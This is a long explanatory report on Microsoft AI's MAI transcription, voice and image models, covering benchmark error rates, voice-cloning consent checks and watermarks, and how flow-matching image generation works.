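| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 5.2% (60 languages) | 3.4% | 2.0%, second |
| MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming | Not published | Not published | 2.5%, first among live models |
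| MAI-Transcribe-2.5 | 4.5% (64 languages) | Not published | Not published |

The average error rate fell to 4.5% with MAI-Transcribe-2.5, reversing the earlier trend even though Microsoft had added more languages. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, reports that the model makes 23% fewer errors than MAI-Transcribe-2 in the 60 languages they share. If the 23% figure also comes from FLEURS, the new model averages about 4.0% on those 60 languages.

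Microsoft also says in a note that it calculates a FLEURS error rate for each recording and then takes the mean, so an error in a short sentence counts for more than one in a long sentence. If a model gets one word wrong in a five-word sentence and none in a twenty-word sentence, Microsoft's method gives 10%, the mean of 20% and 0%. Dividing all the errors by all the words gives 4%. Artificial Analysis weights its results by audio length, which usually brings them closer to what the second method would give. This is another reason not to compare a FLEURS score directly with an AA-WER score.

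Microsoft cut its error rate on AA-WER from 3.0% to 2.0% in five months. Part of the fall could be due to scoring changes, because Artificial Analysis began accepting more number formats and spelling variants in April and May. But the effect on other models was small. Scribe v2 went from 2.3% to 2.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 2.9% to 2.8%.

It is somewhat unclear how much of this improvement came with MAI-Transcribe-1.5. An image description in Microsoft AI's June announcement gives the first model an AA-WER of 2.6%, not the 3.0% that Artificial Analysis published in April. The April figure is more reliable, because the image description also wrongly gives both models the same transcription time.

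No MAI model has led the ranking for finished recordings in any of these results. In June, MAI-Transcribe-1.5 came third behind Scribe v2 and Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview, a model from China's Alibaba with an error rate of 1.7%. According to eWeek, only Alibaba's model was ahead of MAI-Transcribe-2 in September. By November 24, ElevenLabs' Scribe v3 had also passed it, with an error rate of 1.9%, and a preview model from China Telecom had tied it at 2.0%. In early December, Microsoft AI still advertised MAI-Transcribe-2 as second.

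Microsoft did better in the separate ranking for live transcription. MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming had the lowest error rate of 38 models in October, at 2.5%, according to Wallstreetcn. Grok Voice Transcribe 2.0 followed at 2.7%. The live version of ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 was at 3.6%, although Scribe v2 had been well ahead of Microsoft on finished recordings in April.

### A harder test in Arabic

The Arabic recordings in FLEURS are all in Modern Standard Arabic, the language of news and official documents. Everyday speech is in regional dialects that differ from it in vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. *Sada-ASR* (Khaled, Abd-Elnaser and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve systems on both the standard language and dialects. Its 120 hours of recordings, divided into 53,597 clips, include eight dialects from Egypt, the Gulf and the Levant.

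The authors work for EchoNova, a Dubai company that develops Sada-ASR for automated customer service. Their own system came first with an error rate of 11.69%. MAI-Transcribe-2 was second with 13.51%, ahead of Scribe v2 at 16.12%, Google's Gemini 3.5 Transcribe at 16.13% and OpenAI's GPT-Transcribe at 17.03%.

Some of EchoNova's lead comes from how the two systems write numbers. MAI-Transcribe-2 uses digits, and customers cannot turn this off. EchoNova trained its system to write numbers as words, and its scoring program does not convert one form into the other. In Arabic, "twenty-five" is two written words. If the reference has those words and Microsoft's model writes "25", the program counts one substitution and one deletion, although the number is correct. About 9% of MAI-Transcribe-2's transcripts had digits where the reference had none. The model also writes English words in Latin letters,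 which can add errors in the same way.

To estimate the effect, Khaled and colleagues compared the two systems only on clips without numbers or Latin letters. EchoNova's lead fell from 1.83 points to 0.74, and to 0.49 once they also ignored hesitation sounds. In Modern Standard Arabic, the lead fell from 1.38 points to 0.23. In Omani Arabic it rose slightly, from 4.30 points to 4.55, so EchoNova's lead there comes from better recognition.

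Spelling helped Microsoft in Lebanese, the only dialect that MAI-Transcribe-2 clearly won, by 23.05% to 24.96%. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling. EchoNova's system often wrote the Lebanese word for "a lot" with the consonant used in the standard language, and each time the scoring program counted the whole word as wrong. Treating such pairs of letters as equal cut Microsoft's lead from 1.91 points to 0.51, a gap that could be due to chance.

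EchoNova's employees ran all the tests, and the company has an obvious interest in its own system winning. They have less reason to favour one outside system over another, so their ranking of the other eleven is more trustworthy. MAI-Transcribe-2 was the most accurate of those eleven in all nine varieties of Arabic. This is better evidence that Microsoft's transcription is strong across languages, as the company claims, than Microsoft's own FLEURS results, because the recordings were private and the testers worked for a competitor.

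The study also shows that a score on the standard language can understate the errors callers encounter. MAI-Transcribe-2 made errors in 7% of words in Modern Standard Arabic but in an average of 18% across the eight dialects. The test leaves out Moroccan, Iraqi, Sudanese and Yemeni Arabic, among others. EchoNova has released about 20 hours of the recordings and its scoring program, so researchers can repeat part of the comparison or try different rules for digits and spelling.

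## How does MAI-Voice-1 produce speech, and how good does it sound?

Microsoft has not explained how MAI-Voice-1 turns text into speech, and there appear to be no independent measurements of its speed or quality. The most informative test is one Microsoft published in June 2026 to promote the model's successor, MAI-Voice-2. Listeners preferred the newer model about 72% of the time.

### From text to sound

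Most current text-to-speech systems work in three steps. They first divide the text into units, such as letters, word fragments or phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). They also have to work out how to read anything that isn't spelled as it sounds. In "St. John lives on Main St.", for example, the first "St." means "Saint" and the second means "Street".

Next, a neural network predicts a compact description of the sound. This may be a mel spectrogram, a kind of chart that transcription systems commonly use as input, or a series of audio tokens, each representing a short snippet of sound. This step largely determines the pace, melody and emphasis of the speech. For example, the meaning of "I never said she took it" depends on which word the speaker stresses, and the spelling doesn't show which word that should be.

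Finally, another network converts the description into a waveform, the list of numbers that a loudspeaker turns into sound. Microsoft's code samples for MAI-Voice-1 request 24,000 of these numbers per second, or 1.44 million for a minute of speech. In a system that uses 50 audio tokens per second, the compact description of that minute is only 3,000 tokens long.

Microsoft has confirmed very little about how MAI-Voice-1 produces speech. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) does not give the model's architecture, size or training data. On another page, Microsoft describes the model as having a "lightweight next-generation neural TTS architecture", which reveals only that it is a neural network and that Microsoft considers it small. Microsoft also tells developers that the model interprets the text as a whole and adjusts emotion, pace and rhythm to suit it, so it should read a letter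 of condolence differently from a football report without any instructions. Microsoft has not disclosed whether the model produces speech with spectrograms, audio tokens or something else.

### What developers control

The library has six licensed voices, all with US English accents. Grant, Jasper and Reed are male, and Iris, Joy and June are female. Microsoft suggests Reed and Joy only for general conversation, but recommends the other four for emotional speech. With Microsoft's approval, a developer can also have the model copy a real person's voice.

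Developers can send plain text or add tags in SSML (Speech Synthesis Markup Language), which control how a synthetic voice reads the text. Microsoft Foundry's *Generate Speech with MAI-Voice-1*, a set of worked examples, includes one in which the emotion changes from sentence to sentence. The version below uses the same tags with shorter sentences and leaves out the opening lines:

```xml
<voice name='en-us-Grant:MAI-Voice-1'>
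  <mstts:express-as style='excited'>Your flight is on time!</mstts:express-as>
  <break time='500ms'/>
  <mstts:express-as style='calm'>Please have your passport ready.</mstts:express-as>
</voice>
```

- The `voice` tag selects the voice, Grant, and the model.
- The `mstts:express-as` tags set the emotion for the text inside them. The prefix marks them as Microsoft's own addition to standard SSML.
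- The `break` tag inserts half a second of silence.

A complete request puts all of this inside a `speak` tag, which gives the language and declares that the text uses Microsoft's additions. If the declaration is missing, the service rejects the request as invalid.

Another tag, `prosody`, changes the speed, pitch or volume. One example from Microsoft Foundry slows a sentence down and raises its pitch by 5%, then has the voice read the next sentence fast and loud. Microsoft advises developers to use these settings sparingly because too many of them make speech sound robotic.

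Microsoft names the emotions inconsistently. The worked example uses "excited", while the instructions for developers use "excitement" with the same model. Available styles also vary by voice. A wrong name might produce an ordinary reading and no error message, so developers should listen to the results before relying on a style.

### Limits

At launch, MAI-Voice-1 supported only English. Microsoft AI said in the model card that it would "soon" support more than ten languages, but those languages came with MAI-Voice-2 instead. The developer instructions, which cover both models, still list only US English for MAI-Voice-1.

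Microsoft ran the model in three Azure regions, or groups of data centres: Central US, Japan West and Sweden Central. A company in Brazil could still use it, but the text and audio had to travel further, which adds delay. Some companies also have to keep customers' data within a particular country. Microsoft has probably since added at least East US, which its later code samples use.

In Foundry, the model also produces only one speaker at a time. To make a dialogue, a developer can generate each character's lines separately and join the recordings. This works well enough when characters take turns, but poorly when their voices overlap, as when two people laugh together.

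Microsoft promotes the model for audiobooks, but no single request can produce one. Microsoft recommends sending Foundry less than 5 KB of text at a time, because longer requests can return recordings that break off early. It estimates that natural speech runs at 800 characters per minute, so 5 KB lasts about six minutes. A 500,000-character book would need at least 100 requests. For anything over five minutes, Microsoft suggests a separate batch service that prepares the recording in the background.

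### Is it really 60 times faster than speech?

Microsoft AI originally claimed that MAI-Voice-1 could generate a minute of audio in under a second on a single GPU. SiliconANGLE (2025) pointed out that Microsoft had not named the GPU, which matters because some are many times faster than others. When Suleyman repeated the speed claim in April 2026, he did not say how many GPUs it took.

If the claim is true, one GPU could produce the 500,000-character audiobook, which lasts a little over ten hours, in about ten minutes. At 50 audio tokens per second of speech, a system that generates one token at a time would have a third of a millisecond for each, and large neural networks usually need longer. MAI-Voice-1 may therefore generate many parts of the sound at once or use far fewer tokens per second of speech. Microsoft has not described the test, and it may instead have added up the lengths of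 several clips that the GPU was generating at the same time.

A high generation rate is useful for audiobooks, and it lowers Microsoft's costs. In theory, one GPU generating speech at 60 times the speed of playback could keep up with 60 callers at once. But an individual caller gains little, because speech only has to be generated slightly faster than it is played.

The caller notices the delay before the first sound. Suppose one system generates audio at 60 times the speed of speech but sends nothing until it has finished, while another works at only twice the speed of speech but starts sending audio after a tenth of a second. For a 30-second answer, the caller waits half a second for the faster system and a tenth of a second for the slower one.

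Microsoft advertises a delay of under 100 milliseconds for MAI-Voice-1 in interactive use, but does not say what it measured. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* defines delay as the time from submitting the text to hearing speech, so audio that arrives after 100 milliseconds but begins with 250 milliseconds of silence has a delay of 350 milliseconds. Microsoft's figure might leave out any opening silence, or the time the data spends crossing the internet.

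Artificial Analysis measures the generation rate separately, in characters of text per second. Microsoft's claim would equal about 800 characters per second. There appear to be no outside results for MAI-Voice-1 on either measure.

Developers can time the model themselves with Microsoft Foundry's main code sample, which prints how long each request takes. But the sample waits for the whole recording, so it doesn't show how soon a caller would hear something. For live audio, Microsoft Foundry recommends Azure's Speech SDK, a set of ready-made code. On some setups the SDK reports success but returns an empty recording, so Microsoft Foundry's sample checks for this and falls back on the slower method.

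### How good does it sound?

In the model card, Microsoft AI describes the model's speech as natural and expressive but reports no listening test. A PhoneArena reporter who tried MAI-Voice-1 around its 2025 debut found it almost impossible to tell from a real person, but already knew the voice was synthetic and had no human recording to compare it with.

Blind rankings provide stronger evidence. In Artificial Analysis' Speech Arena, listeners choose between two recordings of the same text without knowing which models made them. The *Speech Arena Leaderboard* covers 84 models, and its summary names 11, including the top five. None of the 11 is from Microsoft, so MAI-Voice-1 is either outside the top five or unranked.

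In one part of the Arena, Artificial Analysis has every model copy the same eight voices so that listeners don't simply choose the voice they like best. MAI-Voice-1 would be difficult to enter in this part because Microsoft allows only approved customers to copy voices with it. The other part uses each company's own voices, so the six in Microsoft's library would be enough.

The clearest comparison is therefore Microsoft's own. According to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026), listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2 in 72.1% of 2,500 tests and MAI-Voice-1 in the other 27.9%. With so many tests, chance can't plausibly explain the gap. The choice of texts and voices could have affected it, but Microsoft AI did not describe them in the announcement. The company also had a reason to want a large gap, because it was promoting the newer model.

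With 72%, MAI-Voice-2 beat MAI-Voice-1 by about as much as the Speech Arena's leader, Fun-Realtime-TTS, would beat Kokoro 82M, a small model that anyone can download. Fun-Realtime-TTS is 158 points ahead of Kokoro on the Arena's Elo scale, which converts votes into scores, and a lead of that size means winning about 71% of direct comparisons. This doesn't put MAI-Voice-1 on Kokoro's level, since MAI-Voice-2 may not be as good as Fun-Realtime-TTS. But it does mean many listeners could hear room for improvement in a model Microsoft had called "top-tier" two months earlier.

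Preference tests also reveal little about mistakes, because a voice can sound good while skipping a word or misreading a date. Microsoft says that MAI-Voice-1 "strictly follows" the text, but gives no error rate. Artificial Analysis has a separate test in which reviewers check whether a model correctly reads items such as "Chapter XVII" and "1 tsp of sugar", but there appear to be no published results for MAI-Voice-1.

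### MAI-Voice-2 and the comparison with human recordings

MAI-Voice-2, released on June 2, 2026, speaks 15 languages and can switch between some of them mid-sentence, such as Hindi and English. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) also lists speech with several speakers, which MAI-Voice-1 still lacked in Foundry.

Many of the new voices have 18 styles, including whispering, shouting and "jealous", and developers can adjust how strong a style is. But the Hungarian and Romanian voices have no listed styles in MAI-Voice-2, and neither do Grant, Iris and Jasper, three of the voices Microsoft recommended for emotional speech with MAI-Voice-1.

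Microsoft AI also compared MAI-Voice-2 with recordings of real people in 11 languages. On average, 45.5% of listeners preferred the model, 44% preferred the human and 10.5% had no preference. The model's lead is only about 33 of 2,222 responses, which could easily be due to chance, so the result is best regarded as a draw.

Microsoft AI also called the model's speech "indistinguishable" from recordings of the same voice. The preference figures can't establish that, because listeners might recognize the synthetic voice every time and still prefer it as often as the human one, perhaps because it reads more clearly. The average could also hide large differences between languages, each of which had only about 200 responses.

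In the two tests, listeners liked MAI-Voice-2 about as much as the human recordings and clearly more than MAI-Voice-1, which suggests that MAI-Voice-1 would lose to a human recording by a wide margin. This inference is rough because the human comparison covered 11 languages, of which MAI-Voice-1 speaks at most one, and the two tests may have used different kinds of text.

### Faster versions and MAI-Voice-2.1

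MAI-Voice-2 was a less obvious choice for conversation, because Microsoft AI said in its model card that it prioritized naturalness and expressiveness over uses where delay is critical. For those uses, Microsoft AI released MAI-Voice-2-Flash in public preview on July 23. *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* describes Flash as twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2 and 32% cheaper. Microsoft already used Flash in Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its software for call centres. Microsoft AI said that Flash kept the larger model's natural sound, but gave no listening test to support this.

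On October 1, Microsoft replaced both with MAI-Voice-2.1 and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash, which add eight languages, including Polish, Swedish and Vietnamese. 李 reported for Wallstreetcn that a voice can also keep its identity across languages while taking on a local accent. OpenRouter's *MAI-Voice-2-Flash* (2026) lists December 31 as the last day the reseller will accept requests for the earlier Flash model.

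| Model | Release | Languages | Delay, according to Microsoft | Microsoft's listening tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-1 | August 2025, for developers April 2026 | 1 | Under 100 milliseconds | None at release |
| MAI-Voice-2 | June 2026 | 15 | No figure | Preferred to MAI-Voice-1 in 72.1% of tests |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | July 2026 | 15 | No figure, but "2x faster" than MAI-Voice-2 | None at release |
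| MAI-Voice-2.1 | October 2026 | 23 | About 550 milliseconds | Preferred to MAI-Voice-2 in 58.9% of judgments |
| MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash | October 2026 | 23 | About 45 milliseconds | Only a joint result with MAI-Voice-2.1 |

The delays for the two newest models are for "model inference", which presumably excludes network time. If Microsoft measured MAI-Voice-1 the same way, MAI-Voice-2.1 takes more than five times as long to respond as the original did. A caller would notice a half-second pause, so a company building a telephone assistant would probably choose Flash and accept any loss of expression.

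Microsoft AI has also published a new comparison of the 2.1 models' speech with human recordings. It calls this a Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge machines by whether people can tell them from humans. Of 4,000 listeners, 50.3% rated the models' speech as at least as human-like as the recordings.

The 50.3% includes listeners who heard no difference, so it is less impressive than it looks. Counted the same way, MAI-Voice-2 scored 56% in June. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that quality fell, because the June figures measured preference and the October result combines MAI-Voice-2.1 with the faster Flash model, which may have lowered the average. In a direct comparison with 5,032 judgments, listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2.1 to MAI-Voice-2 by 58.9% to 41.1%.

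### Models that listen and speak

All the MAI-Voice models read aloud text that a person or another model has written. Microsoft has since developed models that answer speech with speech. In August 2026 it was testing one called MAI Realtime with selected partners, according to the Chinese news report *微软测试首款自研全双工AI语音模型MAI Realtime* (钟, 2026). The model can listen while it talks, so a user can interrupt it. It covered 16 languages and had two voices. By mid-November, Microsoft AI listed MAI Realtime 1 among the models on its website.

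On November 18, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview of another such model, Microsoft Realtime Flash 1, for uses such as customer support and booking appointments. In Microsoft's own test on τ³-Voice, a benchmark for voice agents, it averaged 70.9, against 63.7 for OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.1. It did much better than OpenAI's model on telecom tasks but worse on airline ones. The benchmark measures how well an agent handles customers' requests, not how natural it sounds.

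## How does MAI-Voice-1 copy a voice, and what prevents misuse?

MAI-Voice-1 copies a person's voice without further training, a method Microsoft calls voice prompting. Customers must get Microsoft's approval and upload a statement recorded by the speaker. These checks prevent most strangers from using the model, but they do much less to stop an approved customer from misusing a voice, and they don't apply to other companies' cloning tools.

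### How voice prompting works

In voice prompting, the model receives a recording of the speaker as well as the text to read. The model itself stays the same for every voice.

Microsoft has not disclosed how MAI-Voice-1 does this, but Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VALL-E 2*, describe an earlier Microsoft research model in detail. It works much like a language model that predicts the next word of a text:

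1. An audio codec, software that compresses sound, turns the sample into audio tokens, eight for each brief moment of speech.
2. The model receives the words spoken in the sample, the new text and the sample's tokens.
3. One network predicts the first token for each moment of the new speech, working from beginning to end. A second network fills in the other seven.
4. A decoder turns the tokens into sound.

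Suppose the sample is a woman saying "The shop closes at five", and the new text is "Your parcel has arrived". The model has the text of both sentences but a recording of only the first. The most probable continuation of the recording is the same woman reading the second.

The original VALL-E needed only three seconds of speech to copy a voice, and it also reproduced the speaker's emotion and the sound of the room. If MAI-Voice-1 works similarly, a sample recorded in an echoing kitchen could produce speech that echoes too.

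Customers copy a voice with MAI-Voice-1 through Personal Voice, an existing Azure feature. They submit a recording of the voice once. According to Microsoft's *Get a speaker profile ID for the personal voice*, the service turns the recording into a speaker profile and returns an identification code, which the customer sends with each text to be spoken.

Microsoft also sells an older method, called professional voice, that trains a separate model for each speaker. Microsoft says this method needs 300 to 2,000 recorded utterances, or about 30 minutes to 3 hours of speech, and 20 to 40 hours of computing, while Personal Voice creates a voice in less than five seconds. Microsoft rates the older method's results "highly natural" and Personal Voice's "natural", so an airline that wants one voice for all its announcements might still prefer the older method. But an app that used the older method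 to give 100,000 users copies of their own voices would need at least two million hours of computing.

The older method needed more data, which also gave people some protection. Few people have left half an hour of clean speech where a stranger can find it, but many have recorded a voicemail greeting.

### How long must the sample be?

Microsoft gives several figures for the length of the voice sample, and most of them are compatible. In the model card, Microsoft AI asks for a few seconds of audio and allows up to 120. The 10-second sample Moneypenny mentioned and the one minute given in Microsoft's overview of Personal Voice are both within that range.

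The conflict is over the maximum sample length, which is 120 seconds in one case but 90 in the instructions for Personal Voice, which require 5 to 90 seconds. The model may be able to handle 120 seconds while the service accepts only 90, so 90 is the safer limit for customers. The figures for MAI-Voice-2 also disagree, with 5 to 60 seconds in Microsoft AI's model card and 10 to 120 in Microsoft's developer instructions. A clean recording of 10 to 60 seconds is within all of these ranges.

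### The four steps

Customers must first apply for what Microsoft calls Limited Access. Under rules published by July 2025, Microsoft accepts only customers who work directly with its account teams, and it rejects applications sent from personal email addresses. It usually replies within 5 to 10 business days. Applicants must choose their intended use from a list, and approval covers only that use.

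The list for Personal Voice is short. In a transparency note from the same period, Microsoft allows four uses:

- apps in which the customer controls what the voice says and users cannot share the recordings
- dubbing for entertainment
- business content such as advertisements and internal messages
- translation of videos

The note also bars apps in which the voice reads "open-ended content", which seems to exclude a chatbot that answers freely in a cloned voice. In the model card for MAI-Voice-1, Microsoft AI suggests that authors could narrate their blogs and books in a copy of their own voice. The 2025 note allows this use with the older method but does not list it for Personal Voice. Microsoft may have added it to the list since, but it would be safer for an author to ask Microsoft before relying on the model card.

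In the second step, Microsoft gives approved customers access to the programming interface for creating voices.

The third step is to upload the sample with a recorded consent statement, using wording that Microsoft supplies. Speakers give their first and last name, name the company, and say they are aware that it will use recordings of their voice "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". The customer also types in the speaker's and company's names, which must match the recording. The statement must be in the same language as the sample.

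Microsoft says in its privacy documentation that it "may" then transcribe the recorded statement to see whether it follows the script. It also "may" compare voice signatures, which are lists of numbers describing how a person sounds, to confirm with "reasonable confidence" that the statement and the sample come from the same speaker. Elsewhere, Microsoft describes the comparison as a normal part of the process. VentureBeat reported that customers of an earlier voice-copying product could not begin creating a voice until the recordings matched. Microsoft probably runs the check routinely, but its wording does not commit it to checking every voice, and it gives no error rate.

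In the fourth step, the customer sends a text with the speaker's identification code, and MAI-Voice-1 reads it aloud in the copied voice.

### Which uses are barred?

Microsoft's code of conduct for AI services forbids customers from impersonating anyone without "explicit and valid consent". Customers may not imitate the voices of politicians or government officials even with consent, so a senator could not use the service to generate campaign messages in her own voice. Customers must also disclose that a voice is synthetic.

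The code has stricter rules for apps that let members of the public copy their own voices. These apps must reject existing recordings and give users a new script to read each time, which makes it harder to submit a clip of someone else from the internet. They must also let users withdraw their voice at any time.

Microsoft does not apply the same rule to its own customers. Its upload page accepts prerecorded files for both the consent statement and the voice sample, so Microsoft has to trust the customer about where the recordings came from.

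### Could a listener tell?

Microsoft appears to have published no test of how often people mistake a MAI-Voice-1 copy for the real speaker. Its older research suggests that listeners can't rely on being able to tell. In tests by Chen and colleagues, VALL-E 2's copies scored higher than genuine recordings for accuracy, naturalness and similarity to the speaker. A copy can sound closer to a voice sample than another genuine recording does because it imitates that sample, while people's voices vary between recordings. The tests used two collections of recordings of people reading aloud, so the result may not hold for an emotional conversation with a relative.

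For MAI-Voice-2, Microsoft AI published five clips that switch between a human recording and the model's imitation, and invited visitors to identify where the switch happens. This is a harder test for the model than separate clips, because listeners hear the two voices one right after the other. But Microsoft chose the clips and has not published how well visitors did.

Microsoft adds a watermark, a hidden signal in the audio, to speech made with Personal Voice, so software might detect synthetic speech even when people can't. According to the transparency note, the watermark identifies Azure as the source and which voice was used. Li (2025), in *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech*, reports that Microsoft's detector was more than 99.7% accurate on average after various kinds of audio editing. Li does not list the edits or say how often the detector wrongly finds a watermark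 in genuine speech.

These statements date from before MAI-Voice-1 was added to Personal Voice, and Microsoft AI does not mention a watermark in the model card. The model's output probably carries one because it goes through the same feature, but Microsoft would need to confirm this.

Even a reliable watermark is more useful to investigators than to victims. Only eligible customers can get the detector, by request from Microsoft, so someone who receives a call from a supposed grandson can't check for the watermark. A missing watermark also doesn't prove that a voice is real, because the caller may have used another company's tool.

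### What the safeguards stop

The application process probably prevents the most misuse. A fraudster cannot open an account with a personal email address and copy a stranger's voice the same day. But the process relies on what applicants say about themselves. A real company with a plausible project could pass the review and then use the model for something else, and Microsoft does not say in its published rules that it inspects the finished product.

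The voice comparison stops a customer from pairing a celebrity's podcast with a consent statement read by a colleague, because the voices would differ. It is weaker against a forged statement. The wording is public and nearly the same every time, so someone could use another tool to generate the statement in the celebrity's voice, and both recordings would then sound like the same person. The consent check is a form of voice identification, and Microsoft listed "spoofing voice identification" among the risks of VALL-E 2.

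Other companies use less predictable statements. According to *Voice cloning consent*, Speechify requires speakers to read a phrase it issues, and checks the recording against both the phrase and the voice being copied. Until recently, Speechify also accepted a name and an email address as evidence of consent. Its *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent* set that option to end on September 23, 2026. Hugging Face's *Voice Cloning with Consent* describes a system that writes new sentences for every session, such as a statement of consent followed by a remark about the weather.

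A new phrase prevents anyone from reusing an old recording. But a good cloning tool can read any phrase, so the company would also need to detect synthetic speech to prevent forgery. However, anyone who can forge the statement already has a convincing copy of the voice and would gain little by applying to Microsoft for another.

Misuse by an approved customer is harder to prevent. Suppose an actor agrees to let a company use her voice in a training video, and the company later uses it in an advertisement she would have refused. The recorded statement does not help her because it does not mention the purpose or duration of the use. Microsoft requires a separate written agreement that covers both, but the actor would probably have to enforce it herself.

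Microsoft can also cut off a customer who breaks its rules, but only if it learns of the violation. It says it does not store the text that customers send for immediate conversion into speech, or the resulting audio. This protects customers' privacy, but Microsoft may have no record of what a cloned voice said. An investigation would depend on someone saving the recording and on the watermark surviving in it.

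### What Microsoft did with its other voice models

None of these safeguards affects voice-copying software that people run on their own computers. Microsoft learned this with VibeVoice, a speech model it made free to download on August 25, 2025, three days before it introduced MAI-Voice-1 in Copilot. Microsoft says in *VibeVoice* (2025) that it removed the code on September 5 after finding that people had used it in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent", but does not say what they had done. It could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. In August 2026, a version of VibeVoice was still online, with instructions for copying a voice from a reference recording. MAI-Voice-1 runs only on Microsoft's computers, so the company can withdraw access at any time.

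Microsoft had been more cautious with VALL-E 2 in June 2024. Microsoft's *VALL-E Family* calls the model "purely a research project" and says the company has no plans to put it in a product or give the public access. It warns that people could use the model to impersonate a specific speaker, though it does not directly give misuse as the reason for withholding it.

Microsoft was already selling voice copying to approved customers when it decided against releasing VALL-E 2. Li says the company had announced the general availability of Personal Voice only weeks earlier, on May 21, 2024. The controls around MAI-Voice-1 are therefore what distinguish it, since there is no sign that the technology itself has become harder to abuse.

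In the VALL-E 2 statement, Microsoft said that a version for real-world use should include a procedure to ensure that speakers approve the use of their voice and a model that detects synthetic speech. Personal Voice has the approval procedure. The watermark only partly meets the need for detection, because its detector recognizes speech from Microsoft's own service and would miss a copy made elsewhere.

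### Is unlicensed cloning impossible?

Microsoft AI made a much stronger claim for MAI-Voice-2 in June 2026: "No unlicensed voice cloning is possible." It said the system itself enforces consent and allows only authorized, licensed voices in production. Yet the model card lists the same four steps as for MAI-Voice-1.

The claim would be literally true only if Microsoft checked every voice and caught every mismatched speaker and forged statement. "May" and "reasonable confidence" are weaker commitments than that. A licence would also have to cover everything the customer later did with the voice, which a recording made at the start can't guarantee.

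In the 2025 transparency note, Microsoft said that customers using Personal Voice to translate videos did not have to send it a consent recording from each speaker. They still needed the speakers' permission, but Microsoft had no recording to verify it. Microsoft has not said whether MAI-Voice-2 is available for video translation or whether this exception still applies.

A more defensible claim is that nobody can copy a voice with MAI-Voice-2 without Microsoft's approval and some evidence of consent. These requirements are stricter than the name and email address Speechify used to accept, but a dishonest customer could still get around them.

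## How does MAI-Image-2 make an image, and what was it trained on?

MAI-Image-2 starts with random noise and turns it step by step into a picture that matches the prompt. Microsoft trained it on more than a billion images, some from licensed collections and some from the public web. The company has disclosed more about this model than about its two speech models, but it has not said how many of the images it had permission to use.

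### Learning a direction

Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026) describes the system as a diffusion model, which turns noise into images, and lists flow matching as the training method. Lipman, Chen and colleagues introduced this method in *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (2022). The network learns how much to raise or lower each number in a noisy image to turn the image into a real one.

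A colour picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels consists of about 3.1 million numbers, three for each pixel. In the standard form of flow matching, each round of training has four steps:

1. The software takes a real image, x₁, with its caption, and generates an equally long list of random numbers, x₀.
2. It picks a random time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two: xₜ = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·x₁. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the finished image.
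3. From the mixture, the time and the caption, the network predicts x₁ − x₀, the direction from the noise to the image.
4. The software squares the difference between the prediction and the true value, then adjusts the network slightly to make that error smaller.

On a brightness scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a single pixel might have a value of 0.8 in the photograph and −0.4 in the noise. At t = 0.25, the mixture is 0.75 × (−0.4) + 0.25 × 0.8 = −0.1. The correct prediction is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network predicts 1.0, its squared error is 0.04.

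The correct prediction for this pair is 1.2 at every value of t, because the mixture moves from noise to image in a straight line at constant speed. At t = 0.25, three quarters of the distance remains, so the pixel increases by 0.75 × 1.2 = 0.9, from −0.1 to 0.8.

### From noise to a picture

When a customer requests a picture, the software generates fresh noise. It has no real image to aim for, so it runs the network to get a direction, moves every number a little way in that direction, and repeats these two steps until t reaches 1.

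It needs several steps because the first prediction is vague. Suppose half the training images with a certain caption were night scenes, in which our pixel was −0.8, and half were day scenes, in which it was 0.8. Pure noise contains no hint of either, so the prediction with the smallest average error points to the midpoint, 0. A single large step would leave the pixel there, at a mid-grey that occurs in neither scene. The table shows what happens in four steps if the network is perfectly trained and the noise follows the usual bell curve:

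| Time | Pixel value | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | −0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | −0.23 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 | −2.14 |
| 1 | −0.79 | Finished |

The pixel first drifts towards grey. By the halfway point, its value is about twice as likely to have come from a night scene as from a day scene, and the pixel reverses direction. At t = 0.75 the odds are more than a hundred to one in favour of night, and the last step moves the pixel almost to −0.8. In a full picture, the network predicts all the values together, so neighbouring pixels end up as parts of the same scene.

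Each training target points to one particular image, so no training example has the averaged direction in the first row as its target. Lipman and colleagues proved that training on these individual targets is equivalent, on average, to training on the averaged direction, which would be impractical to calculate. They also noted that straight lines between individual pairs don't guarantee the most direct route overall, and in this example the pixel takes a detour.

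Microsoft does not confirm that MAI-Image-2 uses the straight-line formula. Flow matching also works with other routes from noise to image, including the curved ones of older diffusion models, so the "flow-matching loss" in the model card could mean any of them. The straight line is the most likely choice. Lipman and colleagues found that a version of it that leaves a trace of noise in the final image made training and generation faster. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) used the straight line in a text-to-image model with 8 billion parameters, and *Solving Inverse Problems with Flow-based Models via Model Predictive Control* (2026) calls it a common choice.

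The card also omits the number of steps, how the caption enters the network, and whether the model works on pixels or, like many image generators, on a compressed version of the picture. The number of steps largely determines the speed, because each step runs the whole network. Microsoft may have doubled the speed in Foundry and Copilot by cutting steps, but it has not explained the speedup.

### Size and limits

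MAI-Image-2 has between 10 and 50 billion non-embedding parameters. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and this count excludes those that convert a prompt's tokens into numerical form. At the common two bytes each, the counted parameters take up 20 to 100 gigabytes of memory. Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.5 Model Card* (2026) gives an exact figure of 20 billion for the successor. MAI-Image-2 may be about the same size, but Microsoft says it rebuilt the newer model from the ground up.

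Suleyman told VentureBeat that fewer than ten people worked on the image team. The team trained the model from January to March 2026, according to the card. The Foundry version is dated February 20, so developers may have received a build from before training ended, unless the date refers to something else.

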